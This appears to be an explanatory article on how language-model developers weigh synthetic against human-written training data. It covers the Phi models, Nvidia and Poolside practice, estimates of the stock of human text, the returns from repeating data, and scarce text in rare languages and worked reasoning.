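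Microsoft's own Phi models are the best-known example of training on synthetic data. *Synthetic data powering pretraining* (2026), a set of lecture slides by an Nvidia researcher, traces their history. Phi-1, a 1.3-billion-parameter model from 2023, trained on about 7 billion tokens and scored 50.6% on HumanEval, rivalling models ten times its size. The slides describe all 7 billion tokens as synthetic, but Microsoft's paper on Phi-1 describes only about 1 billion that way and the rest as filtered web data. By 2024, about 40% of the training data for the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 was synthetic. Phi-4 beat its teacher model, GPT-4o, on tests of graduate-level science and competition maths.

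That result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a student model can only be a worse copy of its teacher, but it is weaker evidence about general ability because textbooks and exercises resemble the tests. The slides also describe two limits to the Phi approach. First, it does not scale, because nobody can list everything a model ought to know. Phi-4's pool of about 400 billion synthetic tokens was far short of the roughly 10 trillion that the slides say a frontier model needs. Second, a planned curriculum can miss abilities that users expect but never mention.

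Nvidia uses synthetic data at every stage. Greco, Mulepati and colleagues (2026), in *NeMo Data Designer*, present the company's open-source tool for making it, and say that rewritten web text commonly adds tens of billions to trillions of tokens to pre-training. For its Nemotron 3 models, Nvidia generated data for code, science, database queries, web search and the use of tools, among other things. Greco and colleagues don't treat volume as enough. They say that usefulness depends on controlling variety, checking correctness and grounding the text in real data, which is close to what the research on collapse suggests. (Nvidia also sells the chips that generate all this text, so it has an interest in the practice.)

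Poolside's position is more moderate, and its reasons are practical. Abdin, who leads its synthetic data work and was first author of the Phi-4 report, says synthetic text complements human text rather than replacing it. Human documents often leave out the plan or reasoning behind them, which a synthetic rewrite can spell out. Synthetic text made up 13% of the pre-training mixture for the Laguna XS.2 model, and by mid-2026 Poolside had 6 trillion synthetic tokens available.

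*Rethinking AI infrastructure after the synthetic turn* (Langlais, 2025) describes Common Corpus, an openly licensed collection of 2 trillion tokens from the French company Pleias. In November 2025, Pleias also released SYNTH, a wholly synthetic training set built from Wikipedia articles. The company argues that collapse studies test crude methods that hardly resemble current practice.

That criticism is fair for most of the experiments with repeated self-training, in which small models trained on raw continuations of text. The worry about narrowing remains, because careful generation can prevent nonsense and still leave out whatever its designers didn't think of. The Nvidia researcher's own slides cite Langlais on the abilities that users tacitly expect.

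### How much human text there is

A lab that excludes synthetic text has to find enough human text. In 2024, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the public stock of human text was about 300 trillion tokens after adjusting for quality and repetition, with a plausible range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Pablo Villalobos, who led that work, told the publication Transformer that developers could run out of new text as soon as 2028, but more likely in the 2030s.

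Microsoft's 30-trillion-token run for MAI-Thinking-1 equaled a tenth of the central estimate. If training runs doubled in size every year, they would reach the full 300 trillion tokens in a little over three years. But no single lab can collect the whole stock, and a lab with strict rules can collect much less. Kandpal and colleagues had about 460 billion tokens left after filtering the Common Pile, 1.5% of what Microsoft used.

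The supply of particular kinds of text currently matters more than the total supply. Microsoft had to train repeatedly on its small maths collection while leaving most of its web pages unused, and more crawling would probably not have fixed the shortage of maths text.

### Repeating the same text

Repetition is the obvious way to stretch a small corpus. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff and colleagues measured how quickly it loses its value. If a corpus has $U$ distinct tokens and the model goes through it $R$ more times after the first pass, the training is worth about as much as

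$$D' = U + U R^* \left(1 - e^{-R/R^*}\right)$$

tokens of fresh text, where their experiments put $R^*$ at about 15.4. The formula gives these values:

| Passes over the corpus | Equivalent passes' worth of fresh text |
|---|---|
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 6 | 5.3 |
| 16 | 10.6 |
| 20 | 11.9 |
| No limit | 16.4 |

The first few repeats are therefore almost as good as new text, while the twentieth pass is worth only about 30% as much. The first Comma model was trained on most of its better sources about six times, which should have done little harm. The second was trained on some of them up to 16 times, and Kandpal and colleagues think it would have done better with a mixture designed for the longer run. The formula comes from experiments that repeated whole web corpora with models of up to 9 billion parameters, so it may be less accurate for a small maths collection inside a much larger mixture.

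Poolside at first favoured quality over quantity in its training data, which worked while training runs were short. As the runs grew longer, the model saw the best documents too often and stopped learning from them earlier than the team wanted. Replacing some of the repeats with rewritten versions consistently helped, although Abdin warns against reading much into the exact numbers. A lab with a human-only rule can't use such rewrites, so it has to choose between repeating good documents more often and adding weaker ones.

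### Fees, rare languages and worked reasoning

The remaining option, buying or commissioning text, is expensive. Kandpal and colleagues cite an estimate that paying people to write a pre-training corpus, even at low wages, would cost billions of dollars. Few labs pay anything like that, because they take most of their text from the web without payment. But the more a lab depends on human writing, the more it stands to lose if courts or new laws require it to pay. Generating synthetic text also costs money for computing, and it doesn't remove the risk of having to pay for human writing if the generator learned from the same unlicensed pages.

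Some kinds of text are so scarce that labs can't buy enough of them. FineWeb-2, the main source of non-English text for Apertus, covers 1,811 languages, but the 40 largest account for almost 98% of its documents. The others have about 62,000 documents each on average, while Russian has 605 million. Training repeatedly on the same documents can't help much when a language has so little text.

Synthetic text is a doubtful remedy for a shortage of text in a language, because models write worst in the languages they have seen least. For Romansh, a Swiss language with about 60,000 speakers, Hernández-Cano and colleagues relied mainly on human work. They turned dictionary entries and existing translations into about 47,000 training examples, and used a Qwen model to score the translated sentence pairs and reject poor ones. Microsoft similarly used models to select text but not to write it. This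 approach is slow, and it requires existing dictionaries and translations.

Worked reasoning is also scarce because people usually publish a finished proof or program without the false starts and checks that led to it. Nguyen and colleagues conclude from their comparisons that permissively licensed human text alone is not enough to teach advanced reasoning. Synthetic text has an advantage here because a program can often check the answers. Microsoft only postponed the problem by excluding synthetic text, since MAI-Thinking-1 later had to produce its own reasoning during reinforcement learning.
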